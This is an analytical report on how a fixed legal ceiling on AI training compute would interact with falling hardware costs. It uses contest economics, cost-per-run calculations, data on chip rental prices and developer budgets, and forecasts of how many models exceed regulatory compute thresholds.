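# Falling hardware costs and more entrants at a fixed training-compute ceiling

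## A ceiling on training compute, and the race as a contest

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. A ceiling on it would set a fixed legal limit on the operations a developer could use in one training run. Chips and energy would keep getting cheaper, so a run at the ceiling would cost less each year, and more firms and states could afford one. It is unclear how the additional entrants would affect the race. They could raise or lower total spending. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run, could catch up with the best models sooner. The leader could also be pushed to compete in ways that the ceiling does not cover.

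As of December 2026, no government has a ceiling on training compute in force, and nobody has observed a capped AI race. Any claim about how one would go must therefore be inferred from the economic theory of contests, data on hardware and developers, and other competitions that cap what each side may spend.

### Training compute and what it tracks

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a basic arithmetic step on numbers stored as digits and an exponent (for example, 12.345 as 12345 × 10⁻³). Engineers measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, compares the compute a task uses to the distance a car has traveled. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that an Nvidia A100, an AI chip rated at 312 trillion FLOP/s, performs about 1.9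 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, a figure that recurs in legislation, would occupy about 53,000 of these chips for a week, or about a thousand for a year. Real runs take longer because chips seldom reach their rated speed.

Compute tracks capability because of how models are trained. A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts as the model processes data. More parameters and more data both require more operations. Researchers have found regularities, known as scaling laws, that relate the amount of compute to the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error. Models with lower loss tend to perform better on tasks. Developers have acted on this by using more compute. According to Heim and Koessler, the training compute of leading models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010.

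Training compute and capability are only loosely connected, though. Better algorithms steadily reduce the compute that a given level of capability requires. Work done after the main training run, such as fine-tuning on selected examples, can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, according to estimates that Heim and Koessler cite. The best model that developers could train at a fixed FLOP ceiling would therefore keep improving, but more slowly than if they could also increase training compute.

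A ceiling must also specify which computation counts. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the large main run, partly because fine-tuning usually added around 1 percent to the total when they wrote. A recital of the EU's AI Act suggests counting everything that enhances the model before release, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. The choice makes little difference to a rule that only requires reporting, but it would matter a great deal under a ceiling, because a developer at the limit would have a strong incentive to shift operations into an uncounted stage. The analysis below uses the wider count and writes K for the ceiling, the largest amount of training compute, in FLOP, that any one training run may use across all stages.

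### What a ceiling would forbid, and what the law does now

A ceiling would forbid only training runs larger than K. A firm could still own any number of chips, carry out many runs below the limit, hire more researchers, and use any amount of compute to serve finished models to customers. A firm with ten times its rivals' chips could finish a run sooner or do ten at once, but it could not use more than K on any single run.

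A ceiling on training runs differs from a limit on computing capacity because it leaves the price of compute free to fall. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders drafted in March, would halt the construction of new data centers until Congress passes safeguards. This would probably make compute scarcer and more expensive.

Existing legal compute thresholds impose duties on developers without prohibiting any training. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The provider may still train a model with ten times as much compute, under the same duties. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October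 2023 required companies to notify the government of models above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's legislature passed SB 1047, which used the same figure together with a cost of more than $100 million, but the governor vetoed it.

Legal scholars who favor thresholds mostly want them in this modest role. Pistillo and colleagues describe a threshold as "a filter and a trigger" for further scrutiny. Heim and Koessler think compute is too crude a proxy to determine on its own what a developer must do about a model's risks. They would allow precautionary measures that regulators can lift later, but a permanent ceiling would rely on compute more than they recommend.

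Among the American proposals of late 2026, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act comes closest to a ceiling on training compute. Sanders introduced it in the Senate on September 23, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version a day later. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House bill generally defines an advanced AI system as one trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. The bill would bar anyone from training, modifying or fine-tuning such a system until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has its staff and safety rules in place. During the pause, that would amount to a ceiling just under 10²⁵ FLOP. This is low compared with leading models, which David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, put at roughly 10²⁷ FLOP when he objected to a proposed safety cutoff of 10²⁵, according to EconoTimes'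 *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

The bill's compute ceiling would be adjustable and temporary. The head of the new department would adjust the threshold every year. Once rules were in place, the pause would end and developers could again train above the threshold, but they would need federal approval to deploy the result, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The permanent part of the bill is a ban on superintelligence, which *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, defines by a system's capabilities rather than the compute used to create it. Both versions went to committee, and the Los Angeles Times considered them unlikely to pass. Sanders plans to revive the legislation when the new Congress convenes in January, according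 to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

Recent industry proposals rely on measures other than a ceiling on training compute. In October, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, circulated a draft bill that would require testing and independent evaluation and would let the government block a dangerous model with a judge's approval, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. On November 30, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline that went further by including risk assessments before training and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a powerful new model to build its successor. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reported that he rejected a pause or a ban. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute,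 a nonprofit, has drafted an international agreement that does contain a ceiling.

### The race as a contest

Economists use the word contest for a competition in which every contestant pays for its effort whether or not it wins. Lobbying for a license is the textbook case, since a firm that fails to get the license does not get back what it spent on lobbying. AI development is similar in some ways, because a developer whose model comes second has still paid for the chips, staff and electricity. The prize, or rent, is the dollar value of what the contestants compete for. For AI firms, one can think of it as the profit that goes to whoever has the leading model.

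Rent dissipation is the contestants' total spending as a share of the prize's value. If the prize is worth 100 and the contestants together spend 80, dissipation is 80 percent. The level depends on the rule for how spending affects who wins, and there are two standard rules.

In an all-pay auction, the contestant who spends the most is certain to win. Suppose two contestants compete for a prize of 100. If both spend 40, either could spend 41 and take the whole prize, the other would answer with 42, and the bidding would climb until one of them did better by giving up. The other would then want to spend next to nothing, and the climb could start again, so no predictable outlay can last. Hillman and Samet (1987), in *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders*, proved that a stable pattern does exist, in which each contestant picks its outlay at random and every amount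 between 0 and 100 is equally likely. Against such a rival, an outlay of 30 wins 30 percent of the time, so it brings in 30 on average and costs 30. Any other outlay up to 100 also breaks even on average, so neither contestant can gain by switching. Each spends 50 on average, so the pair's average spending equals the full value of the prize, which is called complete dissipation, and each contestant's expected profit is zero. In any one contest, the total may lie anywhere between almost nothing and almost 200.

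A lottery contest, also called a Tullock contest after the economist Gordon Tullock, is more forgiving: a larger effort raises the chance of winning without guaranteeing it. In the simplest version a contestant's chance equals its share of all the spending. If one contestant spends x and the other spends y, the first can expect

100 × x / (x + y) − x.

If the first contestant spends one more dollar, its expected winnings rise by 100 × y / (x + y)². It keeps spending until that gain falls to one dollar. The two contestants are alike, so x equals y, and the condition becomes 100 / (4x) = 1, which gives x = 25. Against a rival who spends 25, spending 25 leaves an expected profit of 25, compared with about 24.4 from spending 20 and about 24.5 from spending 30. Together the contestants spend 50, so dissipation is 50 percent.

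So the same two contestants, competing for the same prize, spend twice as much when a small lead guarantees a win as when it only makes a win more likely. It is debatable which rule suits AI. Che and Gale, in *Caps on Political Lobbying*, list research and development contests among the uses of the all-pay auction. That rule would fit a race in which the first developer past some threshold takes the whole prize. Ordinary competition for customers looks more like the lottery, because a slightly better model does not win every sale.

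### The question in symbols

| Symbol | Meaning | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| K | Ceiling: the most training compute one run may use | FLOP |
| p | Compute price | dollars per FLOP |
| F | Other entry costs: staff, data and experiments | dollars |
| V | Prize, or rent | dollars |
| n | Number of contestants | – |

A run at the ceiling costs pK, and a contestant that wants to match the best-equipped rival's run must find pK + F.

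Without a ceiling, cheaper compute has not made the leader easier to match. Pistillo and colleagues point out that the compute used to train notable models has risen faster than the cost of compute has fallen, so training has become far more expensive. Leading developers have in effect used each fall in price to fund a larger run. A ceiling prevents this because K stays fixed in FLOP while p falls, so the most that anyone can spend on compute for a single run falls in proportion.

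Falling hardware costs may then attract new entrants. Hillman and Samet found that the larger the minimum outlay is relative to the prize, the fewer contestants spend anything on average. Their result suggests that the number of entrants, n, rises as the hardware cost, pK, falls, provided that F does not make up most of the total cost. Heim and Koessler expected a similar effect for reporting thresholds, with a fixed threshold coming to cover more developers, including some with less funding.

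It is harder to tell whether total spending rises or falls. If every contestant carries out one run at the ceiling, together they spend n × (pK + F). A fall in p lowers spending per contestant but may raise n. A leader that can no longer buy a larger run can also spend more on research, data or customers. Che and Gale showed that a cap on individual bids can even raise total spending.

### What the contest picture leaves out

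In both examples one winner takes an indivisible prize. Several AI developers sell their models at the same time, so their prize is at least partly shared. Of the two examples, only the lottery contest can also describe a shared prize. The fraction x / (x + y) can represent a share of the market as well as a chance of winning all of it, and contestants who care only about average returns would spend the same either way.

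The examples also describe a single round in which no spending can be recovered. AI developers compete in a new round for each generation of models, and a firm that loses one keeps its chips, its staff and much of what it learned, so part of its spending is an investment in the next round. Under a ceiling with falling prices, it can also wait, since the same training run will be cheaper next year.

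Another gap is that rent dissipation measures the contestants' spending but not any harm the prize does to outsiders or to the winner. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI who endorsed the Sanders bill, said that superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong", the Los Angeles Times reported. If he is right, V is a gamble whose worst outcomes fall largely on people who never entered the contest, and low spending would not show that the contest is harmless.

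The contest model fits states least well. A government may pay for a training run to avoid depending on a foreign supplier, or because it fears what a rival would do with a lead. Losing would then leave it worse off by more than the money it spent. Hillman and Samet mention an extension by Elie Appelbaum and Eliakim Katz in which the contestants pay for the winner's prize, so they spend to avoid losing as well as to win, and total outlays exceed the prize. Economists usually predict that entry stops when one more contestant would expect to lose money, but an expected loss in dollars need not keep a state out. As pK falls, more states can afford a run.

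## What a training run at the ceiling costs

The largest run that a ceiling permits costs pK, where p is the price of one FLOP of training. Cloud companies rent out chips by the hour, not by the FLOP, so to find p a developer has to work out how many operations a chip will perform in an hour. That number depends on the chip, the software and the kind of training.

### From operations to dollars

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert operations into dollars with a short formula:

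cost = K / (chip speed × share of speed achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

An hour has 3,600 seconds, so the denominator is the number of operations one chip completes in an hour. Dividing K by it gives the chip-hours the run needs.

Nvidia's H100, the chip with the best-documented prices, has a rated speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, but it spends much of its time waiting for data from memory or other chips. If it achieves 40 percent of its rated speed, it performs 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3,600 = 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours. At $2.35 an hour, the rate on a one-year rental contract in March 2026, the run costs about $163 million. The compute price p is about $1.63 per 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the cost of a run rises in proportion to K.

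| Training compute (FLOP) | H100 chip-hours | Chips needed to finish in 100 days | Cost at $2.35 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 0.69 million | 290 | $1.6 million |
| 10²⁵ | 6.9 million | 2,900 | $16 million |
| 10²⁶ | 69 million | 29,000 | $163 million |
| 10²⁷ | 690 million | 290,000 | $1.6 billion |

The 40 percent is somewhat optimistic. For the main stage of training, Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 percent on the H800, a variant of the H100 with slower memory and slower links between chips, and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP then costs about $120 million at 35 percent and $1.50, and about $560 million at 15 percent and $3.00.

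Reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model produces answers and learns from their scores, uses chips less efficiently. Denain and Wu estimate that chips reach 5 to 20 percent of their rated speed in this stage, and they give a lower figure in their appendix. Because K covers all stages, the cost of a run depends on how its operations are split between them. If a fifth of the operations went to reinforcement learning at 10 percent of rated speed and the rest ran at 40 percent, the run would cost about $260 million, and reinforcement learning would account for half of that.

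Lower number precision, by contrast, reduces the cost. A chip works faster on numbers stored in fewer bits, at some risk to accuracy. For training with 8-bit numbers, Denain and Wu use a rated speed of 1.513 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in place of 0.989 × 10¹⁵. If the chips still achieve 40 percent of their rated speed, the cost of the 10²⁶ FLOP run falls to about $108 million. Under a ceiling measured in FLOP, 8-bit and 16-bit operations count equally unless the drafters specify otherwise, so a developer could switch to lower precision and do the same permitted run for about a third less.

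The cost also depends on contract terms, since the $2.35 price applies to one-year contracts. A developer that wants to finish a 10²⁶ run in 100 days needs 29,000 chips, and would pay about $600 million if it had no use for them the rest of the year. Spreading the run over the full year takes only 7,900 chips and brings the cost back to $163 million, but the developer then finishes its model months after rivals that have other work for a large cluster.

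### The long-run trend

*Trends in AI*, a page that the research institute Epoch AI updated in November 2026, estimates that the performance a dollar of AI chips buys grows by 49 percent a year, with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent. Epoch AI divided the combined rated performance of the chips sold in each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025 by what buyers paid for them in constant dollars, then fitted an exponential trend. Price-performance grew by only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, so the 49 percent estimate depends heavily on that one change of generation.

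The institute's earlier figure of 37 percent a year probably came from the method that Epoch AI describes for leading data center chips. That method divides the release price of a complete eight-chip server by eight, so it includes the cost of the server and the connections between chips. It follows the best hardware on offer, regardless of how much was sold. The newer method prices the chip alone and gives most weight to the chips on which buyers spent most. It also values Google's and Amazon's own chips at what those companies pay their manufacturers, well below what an outside customer would pay. The older method is better suited to training runs, which need whole servers, but the newer one better shows what the industry bought.

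A 49 percent gain in performance per dollar lowers the price of a given computation by about 33 percent a year, and a 37 percent gain lowers it by about 27 percent. If the 10²⁶ run costs $163 million now, in five years it would cost

- 163 / 1.37⁵ ≈ $34 million at the older rate, or
- 163 / 1.49⁵ ≈ $22 million at the newer one.

Across the interval around the newer rate, the run would cost between $13 million and $35 million. Epoch AI gave an even lower estimate of 30 percent a year when it announced its hardware database, and at that rate the run would cost $44 million. At 37 to 49 percent, costs fall tenfold in roughly six to seven years, after which a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would cost what one of 10²⁶ costs today.

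Lower precision could speed this up. The newer estimate multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each number, so a chip that doubles its speed by halving the bits shows no gain. But its price per FLOP, which matters under a ceiling, would halve.

So far developers have spent these savings, and more, on larger runs. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 and that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year.

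### Rental prices since late 2025

Hardware costs have been falling, but the price of renting hardware has risen over the past year. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), a one-year H100 contract rose almost 40 percent, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. The firm surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers and also helps to arrange rentals, so it knows the market well but has a commercial interest in it. Its price history, published alongside SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, shows one-year contracts at roughly $3 an hour in 2023, before a two-year decline to the $1.70 low.

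Prices have risen further since March, though the size of the increase depends on the measure. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported a median advertised price much higher than an index of actual transactions. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* collected posted prices in early November for short-term use and reserved capacity. Large customers negotiate, so posted prices probably overstate what they pay.

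| Date | Measure | H100 price per hour | Implied cost of a 10²⁶ run |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | One-year contract (SemiAnalysis) | $1.70 | $118 million |
| March 2026 | One-year contract (SemiAnalysis) | $2.35 | $163 million |
| October 2026 | Transaction index (EconoTimes) | $2.74 | $190 million |
| November 2026 | Reserved, posted (Sarı) | $3.26 | $226 million |
| November 2026 | On demand, posted (Sarı) | $3.92 | $272 million |

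The measures cover different kinds of deals, so the table is not a single price series. Still, if the October 2025 price had followed the hardware trend, the run would have cost $79 million to $86 million a year later, less than half what the transaction index implies.

Renting newer chips saves little. In Sarı's November data, the B200, a Blackwell chip, rents for a median of $7.99 an hour, about twice the price of an H100, and performs a little over twice as many 16-bit operations per second, so nearly all the benefit of its extra speed goes to the company that rents it out. Estimates of how fast B200 prices have risen vary widely. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in AI companies, found a rise of 120 percent between January and late October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. The tracker Silicon Data showed a rise of only 10 to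 20 percent by August, according to the Russian news report *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026).

Chinese renters face similar prices for H100s. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 rental bidding at 88,000, H20 96G annual lease at 43,000* reported an October bid of 88,000 yuan a month for an H100 server. With eight chips to a server, that is about 15 yuan, or a little over $2, per chip-hour.

These prices apply only if chips are available. In March, SemiAnalysis found short-term capacity sold out for every chip type. When it looked for 64 H100-generation chips, half the providers it asked had none. A newcomer that needed 29,000 would have had to wait or build its own capacity.

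### Production cost and scarcity price

Supply and demand both contributed to the rise. SemiAnalysis traces part of it to memory chips, whose contract prices were heading for four to five times their level of a year earlier. Server makers then raised prices by more than the extra cost of the parts, and some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new installations. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52 percent of an AI chip's component costs in early 2024 to 63 percent in late 2025. On the demand side, SemiAnalysis points to coding agents, image and video generation, and the spread of open-weight models, all of which use chips to run finished models.

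By a rough calculation, rental prices are now well above the cost of providing the compute. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data center owned by a large American cloud company and filled with Nvidia's GB200 chips costs $8.5 million a year per megawatt, including the building and servers. SemiAnalysis estimates that a megawatt supports about 480 GB300s, a closely related chip. At that density, the owner's cost is about $2 per chip-hour if the chips are always busy. A GB200 is about two and a half times as fast as an H100 on 16-bit numbers, so at 40 percent of rated speed a 10²⁶ run would take 28 million chip-hours and cost the owner about $56 million. A developer renting H100s at October's transaction price would pay $190 million.

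So p differs among contestants. An owner gives up what customers would have paid for its chips during the run, so in an economist's sense the run still costs it the market price. But it doesn't have to raise that much cash, and it can't be outbid for its own machines. Shortages therefore help those who already have data centers, even if the ceiling is equally strict for everyone.

The cost could fall below $56 million, since that figure includes Nvidia's profit margin. In Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e delivers about two and a half times the rated performance per dollar of a GB300, partly because Google pays manufacturing partners rather than a chip designer with Nvidia's margins. More competition among chip designers could therefore lower p without any technical progress.

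Newcomers' final training runs alone would hardly push chip prices back up if the ceiling K were 10²⁶. One run would occupy about 7,900 H100s for a year, and a hundred would occupy 790,000. According to Epoch AI, a single site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. At a ceiling of 10²⁷, the hundred runs would fill five sites of that size for a year, enough to have a noticeable effect on prices.

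The larger effect would come from the experiments entrants run before the final run and, if their models are any good, from the chips they or others need to serve those models to users. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes this general pattern as a Jevons paradox, in which total spending on a resource rises as it gets cheaper to use, because people use so much more of it. Under a ceiling, this would slow entry, because cheaper runs bring in developers whose models add to the demand for chips, and the higher chip price makes the next developer's run more expensive. SemiAnalysis describes a further loop, in which cloud companies see prices rising and rush to secure hardware, which tightens supply again.

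Shortages like this ease once new factories and data centers open. After the shortage of 2023 and 2024, rental prices fell to $1.70. In the spring, SemiAnalysis expected prices to keep rising, and so far they have, but they can't stay several times above production cost indefinitely unless something prevents suppliers from expanding. The hardware trend is therefore the better guide to entry over five years or more, while the rental price matters more to a developer deciding whether to train next year.

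### Energy

Electricity is a small part of the cost. Rahman, in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, gives the H100's efficiency as 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP/s per watt. If the chips draw full power while running at 40 percent of their rated speed, they use about 50 gigawatt-hours in a 10²⁶ FLOP run. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs $4 million. The rest of the server and the cooling might double that, to about 5 percent of the $163 million.

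Energy is a somewhat larger share of an owner's costs. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* lists operating expenses of $0.9 billion out of a total annual cost of $8.5 billion for the one-gigawatt data center. Energy is only one of those operating expenses, so it can be at most about 11 percent of the total. An unsigned cost model, *Terrestrial Compute Total Cost of Ownership*, puts it at 8 percent.

The energy needed for a fixed amount of training is falling about as fast as the price of the hardware. At Rahman's rate, a run that takes 50 gigawatt-hours now would take about 9 gigawatt-hours in five years. Energy's share of the cost should therefore stay roughly the same unless electricity prices change a great deal, and even if they doubled, the owner's total cost would rise by no more than 11 percent. Cheap power may affect where a data center is built and how soon it can open, but it has little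 effect on who can afford a run at the ceiling.

### Costs that remain when chips get cheaper

The final training run is a small part of what developers spend on compute for research and development. Denain and Wu estimate its share at 9.6 percent for OpenAI in 2024, 22.6 percent for MiniMax and 12.3 percent for Z.ai. The last two are Chinese developers that published their accounts when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. The rest of the spending went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that were never released. The estimates are rough. MiniMax's figure includes a video model that may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train, and excluding that training lowers the share to about 12 percent.

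Compute for research is in turn only part of a developer's budget, as Epoch AI found for the three companies with usable figures.

| Share of total expenses | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for research and training | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Compute for serving customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other | 15% | 23% |
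| Other | – | 27% | 15% |

The Anthropic column is based on press reports from before the company published its accounts. Combining the two sets of estimates puts final runs at about a tenth of all spending at MiniMax and a smaller share at Z.ai.

The leaders' budgets have become much larger. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, at least $5.93 billion of it on training, research and internal use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), which covers the company's October filing for its stock market listing. The $5.93 billion would pay for 36 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at $163 million each.

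Cheaper chips reduce only some of the other entry costs, F. Experiments use the same chips as the final run, so a fixed program of experiments gets cheaper at the same rate. Salaries do not fall with chip prices, and neither does the cost of licensed or expert-written data, which none of the three breakdowns lists separately. Salaries could even rise as more developers enter and compete for researchers.

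For each dollar MiniMax spent on final training, it spent about $3.40 on other research compute and $1.50 on staff. In the same proportions, an entrant with a $163 million final run would spend about $560 million on experiments and $240 million on staff, or roughly $970 million in all. Five years later, at the 49 percent rate and with salaries unchanged, the run would cost $22 million, the experiments $76 million and the staff still $240 million. The final run would be 86 percent cheaper, but the total cost of entry would fall by only 65 percent, to about $340 million, most of it for staff.

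| Cost to an entrant with MiniMax's proportions | Now | In five years |
|---|---|---|
| Final run at 10²⁶ FLOP | $163 million | $22 million |
| Experiments | $560 million | $76 million |
| Staff | $240 million | $240 million |
| Total | about $970 million | about $340 million |

How much an entrant must spend on experiments is the least certain figure in the table. Denain and Wu point out that a follower can skip much of the search by learning from leaders' publications, training on the output of their models, or just knowing that something is possible. Followers would then be expected to devote a larger share of their research compute to final runs. MiniMax does, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to show a pattern. A follower that could skip nearly all the experiments would pay about $400 million to enter today instead of $970 million, a bigger saving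 than two years of falling chip prices would bring.

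## How many firms and states can reach the ceiling

Cheaper computing helps developers with small and large budgets in different ways. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes an access effect, in which a given level of performance costs less each year, from a performance effect, in which a given amount of money buys better performance each year. For developers already at a training-compute ceiling, cheaper hardware no longer contributes to the performance effect. The access effect continues, so others can catch up with them.

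### Access and performance

In the model Pilz and colleagues use, money buys compute at a rate that depends on hardware prices, and algorithms turn that compute into performance. Both steps improve over time. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labeled photographs, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

Pilz and colleagues describe how a new capability spreads through three groups. Large investors, who spend heavily to advance the technology, reach it first. Companies with moderate budgets follow once training has become cheaper, and academics and individuals come later still. By then the large investors have more advanced capabilities, because the same improvements let them get more from their own spending. They have also increased their spending faster than everyone else, which widens the gap.

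Large compute investors have a smaller lead when performance nears an upper limit. For example, programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, so extra compute hardly improves them. Cheaper training still helps smaller developers at that point, and Pilz and colleagues write that "large compute investors slowly lose their performance lead."

They had in mind limits that come from the task itself. A legal ceiling limits compute rather than performance, so applying their conclusion to it is a derivation, and it carries over only in part. A developer that spends i dollars on a run gets i/p FLOP if there is no ceiling. With a ceiling it gets i/p or K, whichever is smaller. If A stands for the performance that current algorithms get out of a given amount of compute, then

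performance = A(min(i/p, K)).

Suppose a leader has $1 billion for its final run and a follower has $50 million. At the March 2026 rental price of $1.63 per 10¹⁸ FLOP, the leader can afford about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the follower 3 × 10²⁵, a twentyfold gap. If compute per dollar rises by 49 percent a year and neither budget changes, after three years they can afford about 2 × 10²⁷ and 10²⁶ FLOP, and the gap is still twentyfold. Under a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP, the leader can initially use only about three times as much compute as the follower, and after three years both can train at the ceiling.

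Better algorithms can still raise A, and developers do not all have the same ones. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about those of GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues think such advances now spread mainly through leaks, parallel discovery and employees who change jobs. Estimates of algorithmic progress range from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). At those rates, a follower whose methods are a year old would need 10²⁶ FLOP to match what the leader gets from between 1.9 × 10²⁵ and 5.6 × 10²⁵. A developer that reaches the ceiling may therefore still have a weaker model than the leader's, and even a small advantage can be worth a lot in trading or litigation, where the point is to beat an opponent.

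### From cost to a count

To turn the cost of entry into a number of entrants, one needs to know how many firms and states have budgets of each size. A common way to describe such distributions is a power law, in which the number of actors with a budget of at least B is

N = C × B⁻ᵃ.

The constant C sets the overall number of actors, and the exponent a determines how quickly that number falls as the required budget B rises. Halving B doubles the number of actors that have the budget if a is 1, and increases it by about 41 percent if a is 0.5.

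A contestant at the ceiling needs pK + F, so N = C × (pK + F)⁻ᵃ. When p falls by 1 percent, the total cost falls by only pK/(pK + F) percent, because F does not change. The number able to enter then rises by approximately

a × pK/(pK + F) percent.

Model counts give a rough estimate of *a*. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above 10²³ FLOP. Its list of models with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, whose newest entries date from about mid-2025, has 33. The count therefore falls about tenfold when compute rises a hundredfold, so *a* is about 0.5. The true figure for developers' budgets is probably higher, since small models are easier to miss and one rich developer may account for several large ones. The calculations below use both 0.5 and 1.

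For a 10²⁶ FLOP run that costs $163 million, a small team that reuses published methods and data might need only $20 million for everything else. Compute is then 89 percent of its entry cost, and a 1 percent fall in p raises the number able to enter by 0.89 percent if a is 1, or 0.45 percent if a is 0.5.

An entrant that divided its budget as MiniMax does would need about $800 million for experiments and staff. If this spending, F, stays at that level, the final run is only 17 percent of the total budget, and the same fall in p adds 0.17 percent or 0.08 percent.

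However, F would stay that high only if developers responded to cheaper chips by running more experiments, which competition may well push them to do. If they run the same experiments as before, about three quarters of the entry cost falls with p, and the number able to enter rises by 0.75 percent or 0.38 percent.

The differences become large over five years of hardware progress at 49 percent a year:

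| Entrant | Entry cost now | In five years | Growth in number able to enter, a = 1 | Growth, a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small team, F = $20 million | $183 million | $42 million | 4.4-fold | 2.1-fold |
| MiniMax's proportions, same experiments | about $970 million | about $340 million | 2.9-fold | 1.7-fold |
| MiniMax's proportions, F stays at $800 million | about $960 million | about $820 million | 1.2-fold | 1.1-fold |

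In the last row, even free compute would increase the count by only about 20 percent when a = 1. The count therefore depends more on how much a newcomer must spend on experiments and staff than on whether hardware improves by 37 or 49 percent a year.

The formula also keeps every actor's budget constant. In recent years, money has flowed into AI quickly enough to raise C, and most of the growth in large models has come from bigger budgets. Epoch AI found that its projections of model counts depend little on hardware price-performance, partly because future investment is much more uncertain than future hardware prices. Its range for investment in the largest run spans a factor of about 300 by 2030, compared with 3 to 10 for hardware and run length. The finding therefore does not show that cheaper hardware would bring in few developers at a fixed ceiling.

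### Models above 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP

Forecasts of how many models will pass today's regulatory thresholds also give an estimate of how many runs could reach a ceiling at the same level. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, start from the total compute the world will use for AI, which they expect to grow 4.1-fold a year. This figure is a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4-fold and 6.3-fold, with the lower one given three times the weight. They assign 40 percent of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028.

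They then divide this training compute among models of different sizes. Between 2017 and 2023, models in each tenfold band of size together received about ten times as much compute as those in the band below, so each band contained roughly the same number of models. The largest run of the year takes between 5 and 50 percent of the total in most of their simulations. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with different values and obtained these cumulative counts:

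| By the end of | Above 10²⁵ FLOP, median (90% interval) | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Above 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

When Kumar and Manning tested the method on 2020 to 2023, their intervals contained every observed count, but this is weak evidence that it predicts well because they had fitted it to data from 2017 to 2023. Its estimate for the end of 2024 is better evidence. The method gave 23 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and Epoch AI had found 24, although Kumar and Manning had set the size of that year's largest model by hand.

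Epoch AI's list from about mid-2025 fits the forecast for the end of that year. It had 33 models, already above the interval's lower bound of 32, and Epoch AI named 22 more that might exceed 10²⁵ FLOP. If all of them did, the total would be 55, still inside the interval. The list is too old to test the forecast for 2026. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were expected to pass 10²⁵ FLOP in the coming months. This is at least compatible with the 32 new models that Kumar and Manning's medians imply for the whole year.

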